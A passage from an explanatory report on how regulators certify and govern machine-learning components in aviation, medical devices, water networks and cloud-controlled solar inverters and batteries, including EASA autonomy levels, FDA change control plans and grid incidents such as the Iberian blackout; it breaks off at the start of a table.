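Some learned functions avoid this problem because a full specification already exists. ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system, uses tables that list the best advice to the pilot for each combination of distance, direction and speed. The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can reproduce a table in far less space, but it makes some mistakes, and a wrong instruction could turn an aircraft towards the one it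 should avoid.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center combined neural networks with stored table entries. They trained the networks on simplified versions of the tables, compared the outputs with every entry, and stored the entries the networks got wrong. In flight, the software would check the stored list first and use the network only if the situation isn't there. The networks matched at least 97% of the entries. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

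Checking every entry restores what DO-178C requires, because the table is the requirement and the engineers have tested all of it. But the guarantee holds only at the points in the table, and real encounters mostly fall between them. The tables for the full system are also up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study. The method doesn't work for the runway camera, because nobody has a table of every possible image and the right answer for each.

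### The standard written to fill the gap

In 2019 EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. The committee first reviewed whether the existing standards suited machine learning, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the review concluded that traditional methods weren't enough on their own. The committee then started on a new standard, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

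The standard would add a stage between the design of the whole system and the writing of its software. Engineers first define the conditions in which the learned component has to work. They then collect data that represent those conditions, train the model, and test it on data not used in training. Conventional software rules apply once the model is frozen and turned into code, but the engineers must also show that it performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in training. Each version of the model can be traced to the data and training run that produced it. This helps an investigator find the source of a fault, but it doesn't explain individual numbers in the network.

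SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US regulator, gives the limits of the draft as of August 2025. The draft covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It could not be used for anything above DAL C. The committee left reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the distillation-column controller in Japan, to a second issue. The first ballot had ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026.

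The standard missed its June date. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as still a draft on 2 October 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a new target of 31 December. The second issue is further off. According to the same page, the committee plans to publish a report on reinforcement learning in June 2027, but it will only identify what the standard lacks. The committee would then have to write the missing part, and the first issue has already taken seven years.

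Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B. The collision-avoidance network's worst failure is catastrophic, so it would fall outside the standard even if engineers had checked every entry, and its maker would have to negotiate separately with each regulator.

### Europe's levels of authority

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, sorts AI by how much authority it has.

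| Level | Who decides and acts | Where EASA covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI informs or suggests, and a person decides and acts | 2024 guidance, 2025 proposal |
| 2 | The AI can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it at any time | 2024 guidance, 2025 proposal |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, with a person monitoring remotely | June 2026 draft |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts with no person involved | June 2026 draft |

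Level 1 is advisory mode, and Level 2 includes closed-loop control under supervision. These levels are separate from the assurance levels. A learned function that adjusts the cabin temperature by itself has more authority than one that advises the pilot on avoiding a collision, but a mistake in the advice could kill everyone on board.

EASA's 2024 guidance rules out learned components at DAL A or B for the time being, and limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to DAL D. It also does not let developers lower the level of a part inside a learned component, although aircraft designers can normally give a part a lower level if an independent part guards against its failure. For air traffic control software, the committee's draft standard extends to the second most severe of Europe's four software levels, a level that EASA's guidance excludes.

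EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and learning from labelled or unlabelled data, according to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025). The proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will adapt these standards to particular fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

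On 3 June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and Level 3, including operations with no person present. The draft was open for comment until 12 August. It isn't law, but manufacturers can use it to see what EASA may ask for. EASA has also applied its earlier guidance to certification projects by attaching special conditions to them.

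Certification has traditionally counted the harm a system could do when it fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. According to an unsigned blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the June draft would let an AI that clearly makes flying safer earn a reduction of one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. People who think delay leads to deaths have long wanted regulators to weigh safety benefits this way. If the provision survives, it could also bring a function rated hazardous down to DAL C, the current limit for learned components.

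The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the only decision-makers. It also warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, and Level 2 gives AI such authority. In the same article, the head of training at a Spanish flight school says that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, or at 3B before 2050. If these second-hand dates are right, EASA is drafting guidance for flights without human oversight about 24 years before it expects to approve one.

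### America's case-by-case approach

The FAA has no detailed rules for machine learning. Under its 2024 roadmap, it works within existing certification processes, starts with functions whose failure would do little harm, and treats a model that has finished learning differently from one that continues to learn in service. A company that wants to use a learned function negotiates an agreement with the FAA on what evidence the agency will accept. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a participant who describes this as industry helping to "teach the regulator".

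The clearest result so far is an agreement between the FAA and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, on a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins already had a conventional algorithm for the job, but it needed much more computing. The function is rated DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins described the network, its training data and its intended operating conditions, and the FAA agreed on a way to show that the network meets the airworthiness rules. The agreement shows that existing processes can handle a low-risk advisory function with an older algorithm to compare it with. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see it as proof that those processes can handle machine learning, which is a broader claim than this case supports.

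Europe was close behind, with EASA expecting its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean had earlier hoped to get a system that spots other aircraft in camera images certified by early 2025. Both dates were forecasts, which tend to slip in this field.

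The FAA also thinks the committee's draft standard concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to show how accurate the model is, how large its errors are likely to be, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. For conventional software, regulators settled for evidence about the development process. Measuring the finished model is feasible for software that advises on cruising altitude, but for software that moves the control surfaces, the FAA would run into the same limit on testing as before.

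Manufacturers want the FAA and EASA to accept each other's approvals, because certifying learned functions twice could make them too expensive. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the agencies agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The strongest evidence against relying on aviation's caution is the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which involved no machine learning. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles of attack, so Boeing added MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and could act again after the pilots had corrected it. False readings triggered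 it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

MCAS did what its requirements specified, so tracing every line of code back to a requirement wouldn't have exposed the problem. Boeing had made its mistake earlier, when it underestimated the worst effect of unintended activation. It rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. During development, Boeing also increased the maximum tail movement per MCAS activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to be taught didn't know about the increase and agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual.

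Boeing employees did much of the FAA's checking, because US law lets the agency delegate approval work to a manufacturer's staff. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX describes pressure on these employees to keep to schedule and hold down costs. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them reported undue pressure. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing good reason to make the new aircraft seem like the old one. Three weeks before the first crash, a new law directed the FAA to delegate more of this work.

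Congress reversed course in December 2020 and tightened FAA oversight of manufacturers with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, which would include a learned controller. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf. It also can't delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

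Congress and the FAA have since loosened two parts of the tighter regime. The 2020 law required new airliners approved after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew. Congress then exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, which the agency had been issuing itself. Neither change lets Boeing approve a new automatic flight control on assumptions that the FAA hasn't checked.

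The limit on machine learning depends on rating how severe a function's failure would be, the same kind of judgement that failed with MCAS. A company under pressure could rate a learned function's failure as major when it would be catastrophic, and the function would then qualify for DAL C. Regulators could catch this by checking the hazard analysis themselves, and the error is easier to catch if two agencies check. Before the crashes, EASA had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX. Afterwards it did its own review and let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA. If the two agencies accept each other's findings on AI, manufacturers will save money, but passengers will lose the protection of a second review.

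### Which limits are likely to move

Regulators mostly describe their limits as a starting point. EASA's 2024 guidance says the ban on levels A and B "will be revisited" once there is experience with the techniques. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows a consolidation phase from 2024 to 2027, then a phase called "pushing barriers". Drafts already change the limits on learning methods and human presence, so neither limit can be relied on as a lasting safeguard.

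The limit at DAL C is harder to move because the experience needed for higher levels builds up slowly. Suppose 1,000 airliners carry the same learned function and each flies ten hours a day. Aviation guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 hours. Under the formula for failure-free running, the fleet could demonstrate that rate with 99% confidence in 46 days. A hazardous failure may happen only once in ten million hours, and demonstrating that rate would take about 13 years without a failure or a change to the model. For a catastrophic failure, it would take about 1,260 years.

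A decade or so of good service could therefore make a reasonable case for level B, but no amount of practical experience could for level A. At that level, regulators would have to either approve only functions with a complete specification, like the collision-avoidance tables, or accept some other kind of evidence, as they did for conventional software. Only a few functions have such a specification, and neither EASA nor the FAA has set a date for accepting other evidence.

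## Updating a learned model after it has been approved

The 13 years of failure-free flying that might support a learned function at level B count only if nobody changes the model in that time. Few makers would want to leave a model unchanged for so long, because its performance decays as conditions drift from those in its training data, and newer data would let them improve it.

Medicine has gone furthest in dealing with updates to approved models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on how to monitor them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally need a new application, so makers usually lock the model once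 they have permission to sell it. A locked model can slowly lose accuracy, but nobody has to report the decline, and the FDA's database of adverse events misses it.

### A plan approved in advance

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical devices get future changes approved in advance, and Congress put this into law in December 2022. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing changes it expects to make later. Under the U.S. Code, changes that follow the approved plan need no new application. The device must also be safe and effective without any of those changes, so a maker can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it.

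The FDA clears most devices by comparing them with one already on sale. By law, it can use only the version it reviewed, so a device changed by a series of unreviewed updates can't serve as the comparison for a new product unless its maker first gets the updated version cleared in a later application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes the three parts of such a plan. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from its own approved plan risks seizure of the product or a court injunction.

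The first part lists the planned changes to the model. The FDA wants only a few changes, each specific enough to test, and all of them must keep the device within its intended use. The maker states how often it will update the model, whether every device gets the same update, and whether a person releases it or the software updates itself. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests fixed limits on how much they can change the model.

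The second part is the protocol for making, testing and releasing each change. It covers how the maker will collect data and keep test data separate from training data, how it will retrain the model, what criteria the new version must meet, and how users will learn of the update. The maker compares each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a version fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version.

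The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what they all do together.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then enters. The maker plans to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom it had too little data at first. If the new version meets the criteria for patient outcomes and adverse events, the maker can release it at the hospitals concerned. If the maker has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, it must submit a new application, even though the plan included the retraining.

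### How makers have used the plans

Few makers have used predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers couldn't identify why so few makers had used them. Timing may be part of the reason, since the final guidance came out two years into the period.

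*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* used a wider count and found 170 devices with plans by April 2026, including some without AI. Of these, 34 were AI devices for radiology, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025 alone. Most of their plans allow retraining on new data, use with more types of equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. None of the public summaries mentioned continuous monitoring or a level of performance decline that would trigger retraining. Makers can leave confidential material out of the summaries, so the full plans may contain both, but a hospital that buys the device can't check.

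There is less evidence on whether updates made under a plan work well. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one such update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans. The original version used only the scan. The new version adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the original if those are missing. The plan required the new version to meet the original pass marks and to be less than 10 percentage points worse than the original version.

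Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version found 34 of them and the new one 37, while false alarms fell from 29 to 26. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the test showed that the update had not made the software much worse. The test can't show how well the software works with today's scanners, because the scans came from records collected between 2005 and 2018. The maker's staff also took part in the study. The same patients would be a poor test for a tenth version, since developers would have had many chances to pick versions that happened to do well on those patients.

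### Europe's clause, and stricter rules elsewhere

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) points out that in the United States the agency for each sector sets policy on such changes, while the European Union has a general law, the AI Act. The Act classes some AI systems that protect infrastructure as high-risk. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check before a product goes on sale, whenever someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

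*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider has to give. A provider might write a page of limits and pass marks, or say only that it will retrain the model to maintain performance. If assessors accepted the latter statement, the clause would exempt almost any retraining.

The EU has delayed the high-risk requirements for medical devices to August 2028. Medical-device law may currently require a new assessment after an update, and the European Commission has proposed adding change plans to it. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the device maker Philips, report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell a model that never changes. They welcome the plans but note that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, which rules out much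 of what innovative systems might do.

The other fields in this comparison are stricter.

| Rules | When the maker retrains the model | Learning while in use |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | No new application if the change follows an approved plan | Possible within limits set in the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No new assessment if the change is in the original documentation | Possible within the documented changes |
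| Safety functions in process plants | The owner evaluates every change and may have to return to the hazard study | No accepted route |
| Aviation | The maker needs approval for a change to the design | Excluded from the 2025 draft standard, ED-324 |

A plan for changing a medical product covers whether the product still meets its pass marks, whereas engineers in a process plant check what else the change affects. The second check matters more for a model that controls equipment, as an example from a water network shows.

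### A change plan for a set of pumps

Suppose a town pumps water from its treatment works to a tank and on to 20,000 homes. To save electricity, a learned model chooses the pressure at the pumping station's outlet every half hour, and an ordinary controller runs the pumps to hold it. Separate conventional software rejects any set point outside 5.0 to 6.5 bar and any change of more than 0.2 bar at a time, because sudden changes can burst pipes. The utility wants at least 2 bar at a sensor on high ground at the far end of the network. A change plan based on the FDA's three parts might look like this, with invented figures.

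| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the same model on newer records, at most four times a year. Add readings from up to ten new pressure sensors. Limits, outputs and the half-hour interval stay the same. |
| Test data | 60 days that the model never trained on, replayed on a simulator of the network: 45 recent ordinary days, the ten days of highest demand on record, and five days with a failed pump or burst main. |
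| Pass marks | The far sensor never falls below 2 bar, and the tank never below 40% full. Average pressure at the far sensor is at most 0.05 bar below the previous version's and 0.1 bar below the first version's. The limits reject no more than one set point in 200. |
| Release | The new version runs beside the old one for two weeks without controlling anything. An engineer then approves it. |
| Going back | If the far sensor stays below 1.8 bar for 15 minutes, or the limits reject five set points in a day, the station switches to a fixed pumping schedule. The previous version may return once an engineer has found the cause. Two such switches in a year suspend the plan until a fresh review. |
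| Effects | Less electricity used. Lower pressure can let dirty groundwater in through leaks, a low tank leaves less water for fighting fires, and frequent changes wear out the pumps. |

Comparing each update with the first version keeps small changes from adding up. Without that comparison, each update could lower the pressure at the far end by 0.05 bar and still pass, for a total loss of half a bar after ten updates, or two and a half years. The comparison limits the total loss to 0.1 bar.

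The test is weak evidence about rare failures. By the formula for failure-free running, 60 days without low pressure give 99% confidence only that low pressure occurs less than about once in 13 days. Testing on more days would strengthen the evidence but leave fewer days for training. The plan therefore relies on the fixed limits and the rollback rule to handle rare events, and uses the test mainly to reject versions that are clearly worse.

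Reverting to the earlier system is less effective for pumps than for software that reads scans. When a hospital reinstalls the old version, it gets the old version's diagnoses again. But if the new pump model has let the tank run down to 40% just before the morning peak, the fixed schedule may need hours to refill it. The 40% limit has to be high enough for the remaining water to meet demand during that time.

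### When the network changes

Suppose a developer builds 400 houses on a hill 15 metres above the far sensor. Water loses about 1 bar for every 10 metres it climbs, so when the sensor reads 2.2 bar the houses get 0.7 bar at most, and less when many people are using water. The plan now has a common-cause failure, because every check assumes the old network. The model's training data, the simulator and the pass marks are all based on that network, so each retrained version passes its test. The rule for going back never applies, because the sensor it depends on is reading normally.

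A pressure sensor on the hill would reveal the problem, and the plan allows new sensors. To keep 2 bar on the hill, the utility would need about 3.5 bar at the old sensor, and the pumps would probably have to exceed the 6.5 bar limit. The plan does not cover raising that limit, so the utility would need a new review. The plan works here only if somebody thinks to install the sensor.

The utility could instead list events that suspend the plan, such as a new pump, a new district, homes above a certain height, or demand beyond anything in the test data. The people who approve housing connections then have to tell the people who run the model. Some changes are never recorded, such as a valve that a repair crew forgets to reopen. Slow changes are also hard to catch this way, because when demand grows by 2% a year, there is no single day on which the network is obviously different.

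The model itself causes some of the difficulty, because once it is in control, new records mostly show the network running the way the model runs it. Each new set of retraining data then contains less information about other pressures, including those the utility would need in an emergency. The FDA's approach to test data doesn't address this problem, since software that reads a lung scan doesn't change the scan.

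Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's concern that a device built on another company's general-purpose model may change when that company updates the model. The FDA is considering responses that range from having the device maker note the change in its own records to requiring FDA approval beforehand. A water utility that rents its optimiser from a cloud service could be in the same position, and its plan for managing updates would be of little use unless the contract stopped the supplier from changing the model without notice.

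### Whether a plan tightens or loosens control

Supporters of change plans can argue that the realistic alternative is a frozen model that slowly gets worse. Under a plan, a company must decide what counts as a bad update before it has an update it wants to sell, and departing from the plan has legal consequences. There are also few plans, so there is little sign that makers have used them to escape review on a large scale.

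A critic could object that a regulator reviews the plan once, while the product may change many times. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan, even when the manufacturer later submits another application. The manufacturer runs the tests and judges the results, and, as the radiology summaries show, it may tell the public little about how it monitors for declining performance. Even if each update is harmless by the plan's measures, the device can end up very different from the one the regulator examined.

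Which side is right depends largely on what the change plan replaces. For medical devices in the United States, it replaces a new application to the regulator, so it removes a check in exchange for tests agreed beforehand. An optimiser that chooses pump set points usually falls outside certification, and the utility can retrain it at any time, so a change plan would add a check. Its value would depend on having an outside reviewer, such as an insurer or a regulator, because a utility that approves its own plan can also relax it when a new version fails the tests.

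An update plan for a learned shutdown system would remove a much more important check, the evaluation of each new version. It could spare the maker repeated paperwork, but 60 days of replayed data can't replace years of operation. An assessor who accepted quarterly retraining on that basis would approve a series of models with almost no record in service.

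## Solar inverters, batteries and other devices controlled from the cloud

A single company's software can reach hundreds of thousands of devices on the power grid at once, whereas a water utility that retrains its pump optimiser changes how one station runs. These grid devices are new, cheap and connected to the internet.

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, while the grid carries alternating current, which reverses direction 50 or 60 times a second. An inverter converts one into the other by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. A program times this switching and so controls how much power the inverter sends out, how it responds to abnormal grid voltage or frequency, and when it disconnects.

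The generator in a conventional power station has a heavy rotor that spins in step with the grid. If another station fails, the rotor slows slightly and releases some of its energy as electricity. Engineers call this response inertia, and it happens by physics alone. An inverter-based resource, meaning a solar, wind or battery unit that connects to the grid through power electronics, has no such built-in response. Its reaction depends on its settings, so two identical inverters with different settings can respond to the same disturbance in opposite ways.

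### A young and fast-growing fleet

Almost 3,000 GW of solar power supplies nearly 9% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). Europe had about 337 GW in 2024, 65% of it on roofs, according to *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade association SolarPower Europe. The association's middle forecast was 816 GW in the European Union by 2030. If that forecast is right, about 59% of the 2030 capacity will be less than six years old, even if nobody replaces any old inverters. If Europe adds only half as much new capacity as forecast, the share will still be about 42%.

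Inverters also wear out sooner than most grid equipment. Owners usually expect to replace an inverter after 10 to 15 years, while the panels last 25 or more. Some makers of small inverters do offer 25-year warranties. Replacement is cheap at large sites. The IEA gives an average price of $28 per kilowatt for inverters, against about $760 per kilowatt for a large solar project in Europe, so the inverter is less than 4% of the project's cost.

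### Who can reach the devices

Makers keep a remote connection to their inverters to monitor and update them. Nobody publishes how much capacity each maker can reach, so DNV estimated it from shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023. These totalled about 350 GW, including 114 GW from Huawei, 54 GW from Sungrow and 30 GW from the German company SMA. DNV assumed that a maker can control or update 70% of what it has sold, which would let Huawei reach about 80 GW, Sungrow 38 GW and SMA 21 GW.

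Estimates of how much solar capacity inverter makers can reach depend heavily on the share of inverters assumed to be accessible. *Proposed amendments to the CSA2*, from ESMC, a lobby group for European solar manufacturers, estimates that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, can reach 168 GW. That figure is the sum of their shipments, so it includes inverters that have no connection or sit behind another company's controls. If 70% were accessible, the figure would be 118 GW. Solar capacity also produces nothing at night and rarely reaches its full output everywhere at once. Even so, DNV counts more than a dozen makers, Western and Chinese, with access to well over 3 GW each.

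Aggregators, companies that control many small devices together, usually have less capacity. The US Department of Energy estimated in 2023 that such pools, often called virtual power plants, had 30 to 60 GW in the United States, mostly in older programmes that pay customers to use less power at peak times. Demand from data centres is now attracting investment. *Your home could help run data centers. How virtual power plants work* (Kim, 2026) describes a partnership between the home solar company Sunrun, Tesla and the thermostat aggregator Renew Home to meet part of that demand. *It’s Happening* (Sinclair, 2026) reports that Google is paying the aggregator Voltus to build a pool of homes and businesses, and that Voltus signals them when the grid is under strain. Utility Dive's *Virtual Power Plants* lists further projects that regulators in Illinois and Minnesota have approved.

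### From a forecast to a switch

Consider the pool of 200,000 home batteries from the earlier example, each able to deliver 5 kilowatts. Early in the afternoon, software in a data centre forecasts the evening's electricity prices, the output of the solar panels and each household's consumption. An optimiser then chooses how much each battery should discharge in every quarter of an hour, d₁, d₂ and so on. It looks for the schedule with the highest

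profit = Σ (price × energy discharged) − wear on the battery

that keeps each battery within its power limit and leaves the household the reserve it has asked for. The data centre sends each home an instruction, such as "discharge at 4 kilowatts until 18:15". A small computer in the home passes this to the inverter, which checks the instruction against its own limits and adjusts its switching.

Companies that control these devices from the cloud mostly use machine learning for forecasting. Tesla describes its Autobidder platform, which trades electricity and dispatches batteries, as a combination of classical statistics, machine learning and numerical optimisation. Kraken, the software business that grew out of the British supplier Octopus Energy, also advertises AI for controlling home batteries and car chargers. Neither company says much about how far a learned model determines each dispatch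 decision.

A machine-learning forecast can affect a lot of equipment even if the optimiser that uses it involves no machine learning. Suppose that 200,000 batteries each hold 10 kilowatt-hours above their reserve, enough for two hours at full power. If the model predicts the evening peak at 18:00 and it comes at 20:00, the batteries will already be down to their reserves, and the grid will lack the gigawatt they could have supplied.

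Nobody approves individual instructions in a pool like this. An optimiser that updates its schedule every five minutes sends up to 57.6 million instructions a day to 200,000 homes. Staff set the limits, watch the total and can stop the software. In some older programmes an operator still decides when to call on customers, and a factory manager may turn down the machines by hand. But Tesla markets Autobidder as a way to earn money from batteries autonomously, and households mostly agree once, when they sign up. Companies adopted this closed-loop control without the years in advisory mode that a refinery would probably require.

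In a review of research on cloud control, *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) concluded that the cloud suits long-term planning and coordinating many units, while fast safety loops usually have to stay in the device because a connection can be slow or fail. For example, an inverter that waited for a signal from the data centre before responding to a short circuit would act far too late.

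### Hawaii in a day

A company can also use the cloud connection to change the fast local behaviour. By early 2015, 12% of the residential customers of Hawaiian Electric, the state's main utility, had rooftop solar panels. The rules had required inverters to shut down at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency. This was sensible when there were few inverters, but now a grid fault could also cut off a large share of the grid's power.

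Hawaiian Electric and the inverter maker Enphase agreed on new settings that would keep the inverters running through brief disturbances. Enphase makes microinverters, small units that sit behind individual panels, and its cloud system was already in contact with each of them every five minutes. The company sent the new settings to some 800,000 microinverters in one day, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*. Together they could deliver up to 140 MW and made up about 60% of Oahu's distributed solar capacity. The update reached about 25,000 systems by the count of Hawaiian Electric's parent company, or roughly half of the 51,000 customers with rooftop solar.

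Enphase estimated that updating the devices remotely saved tens of millions of dollars. At five homes a day, the work would have kept 20 technicians busy for a year. Germany had a similar problem but no remote connection to its solar systems. Its rules had made them switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, so several gigawatts could have gone offline at once. A 2012 regulation required about 315,000 systems to be converted, which took more than two years.

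The Hawaiian update installed fixed settings, used no machine learning and made the grid more stable, but it is still the best measure of how fast this part of the grid can change. The utility had asked for these settings, but the same connection would have delivered different ones just as quickly. Enphase's older microinverters could accept new settings but not every new function. The company told IEEE Spectrum that these units couldn't regulate voltage and that this function would have to wait for its next generation of hardware.

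### When many units behave alike

Small devices are usually a steadying influence because their choices average out. If each of the 200,000 batteries were on or off independently, with even odds, their total output would average 500 MW. It would typically vary by only

5 kW × √(200,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 1.1 MW

If devices with a combined capacity of 1,000 MW all follow one instruction, their output can jump by 1,000 MW, or by 2,000 MW if they are batteries switching from charging to discharging. Any behaviour they share can have the same effect, whether it comes from a cloud service, a factory setting or a regulation.

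In August 2016 the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused short circuits on transmission lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar output stopped. NERC, which sets American grid standards, found that many of the inverters had misread a brief distortion in the voltage as a fall in frequency and had disconnected at once. The equipment was not broken, and changing the settings so that the inverters waited before disconnecting fixed the problem. Similar events followed. In June 2022 a fault near Odessa, Texas, caused the loss of about 2,500 MW of generation, including 1,700 MW from solar plants, some of them far from the fault.

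Grid operators in continental Europe hold enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW. DNV notes that when two French reactors tripped together in 2023, the grid lost 2.66 GW and its frequency fell only from 50 to about 49.88 hertz, far above the level at which it starts to disconnect customers automatically. However, DNV's simulations suggest that deliberate interference with 3 GW of inverters, rather than a simple loss of their power, could have serious effects. DNV kept the details confidential.

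On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal blacked out after the loss of about 2.5 GW, and more than 50 million people lost power. The cause was excessive voltage, not a shortage of power. *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, a question in the European Parliament, cites the Spanish collapse to argue that inverter makers could shut down Europe's grid, but the comparison is weak because the blackout had a different cause.

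A grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and lines, alongside the power that does useful work. A generator that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb it in fixed proportion to their output. If the proportion were 20 units for every 100 MW, a group of plants that cut output by 500 MW would also absorb 100 fewer units, regardless of the voltage. This would raise the voltage, and it would rise further because the lines would be carrying less power.

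Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events that a panel of 49 European experts reconstructed. Just after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 MW near Badajoz, then another 928 MW within two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage at the remaining plants. Spain and Portugal lost synchronization with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the transformer disconnected. Automatic disconnection of customers worked as designed but didn't help, because it was meant for a shortage of power.

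The panel found no single cause for the Iberian blackout. Several large conventional generators failed to provide the voltage support required of them. Operators manually switched the equipment that absorbs reactive power, and only about 58% of it was connected at 12:32, according to the slides for the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Some plants had protection settings below the legal limits and disconnected too early. pv Europe's *Insufficient voltage control decisive Iberian blackout* reports the solar industry's response that renewable plants weren't legally allowed to help control voltage at the time. Spain changed that rule in June 2025. The Spanish government had by then ruled out a cyberattack, according to Enlit.

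Small rooftop systems contributed too, though it is hard to tell how much. Local networks had no production data for units below 1 MW, pv magazine reports, and the panel relied on data volunteered by two inverter makers. Unlike the grid operators, companies with a cloud connection could see what these devices did. The data showed a clear link between high voltage on the main grid and rooftop systems switching off. Demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW in the first minute, and the panel attributes part of this to rooftop solar dropping out.

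Neither the American events nor the Iberian blackout involved machine learning, but both are evidence of what can happen when many pieces of equipment behave the same way. A learned optimiser would make such shared behaviour easier to create and harder to find beforehand. An engineer could have read the Spanish rule and worked out what would happen when output fell, but couldn't do the same with a learned model.

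### What the rules cover

Several sets of rules apply to these devices, and each covers a different part of the chain.

| Rules | What they govern | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
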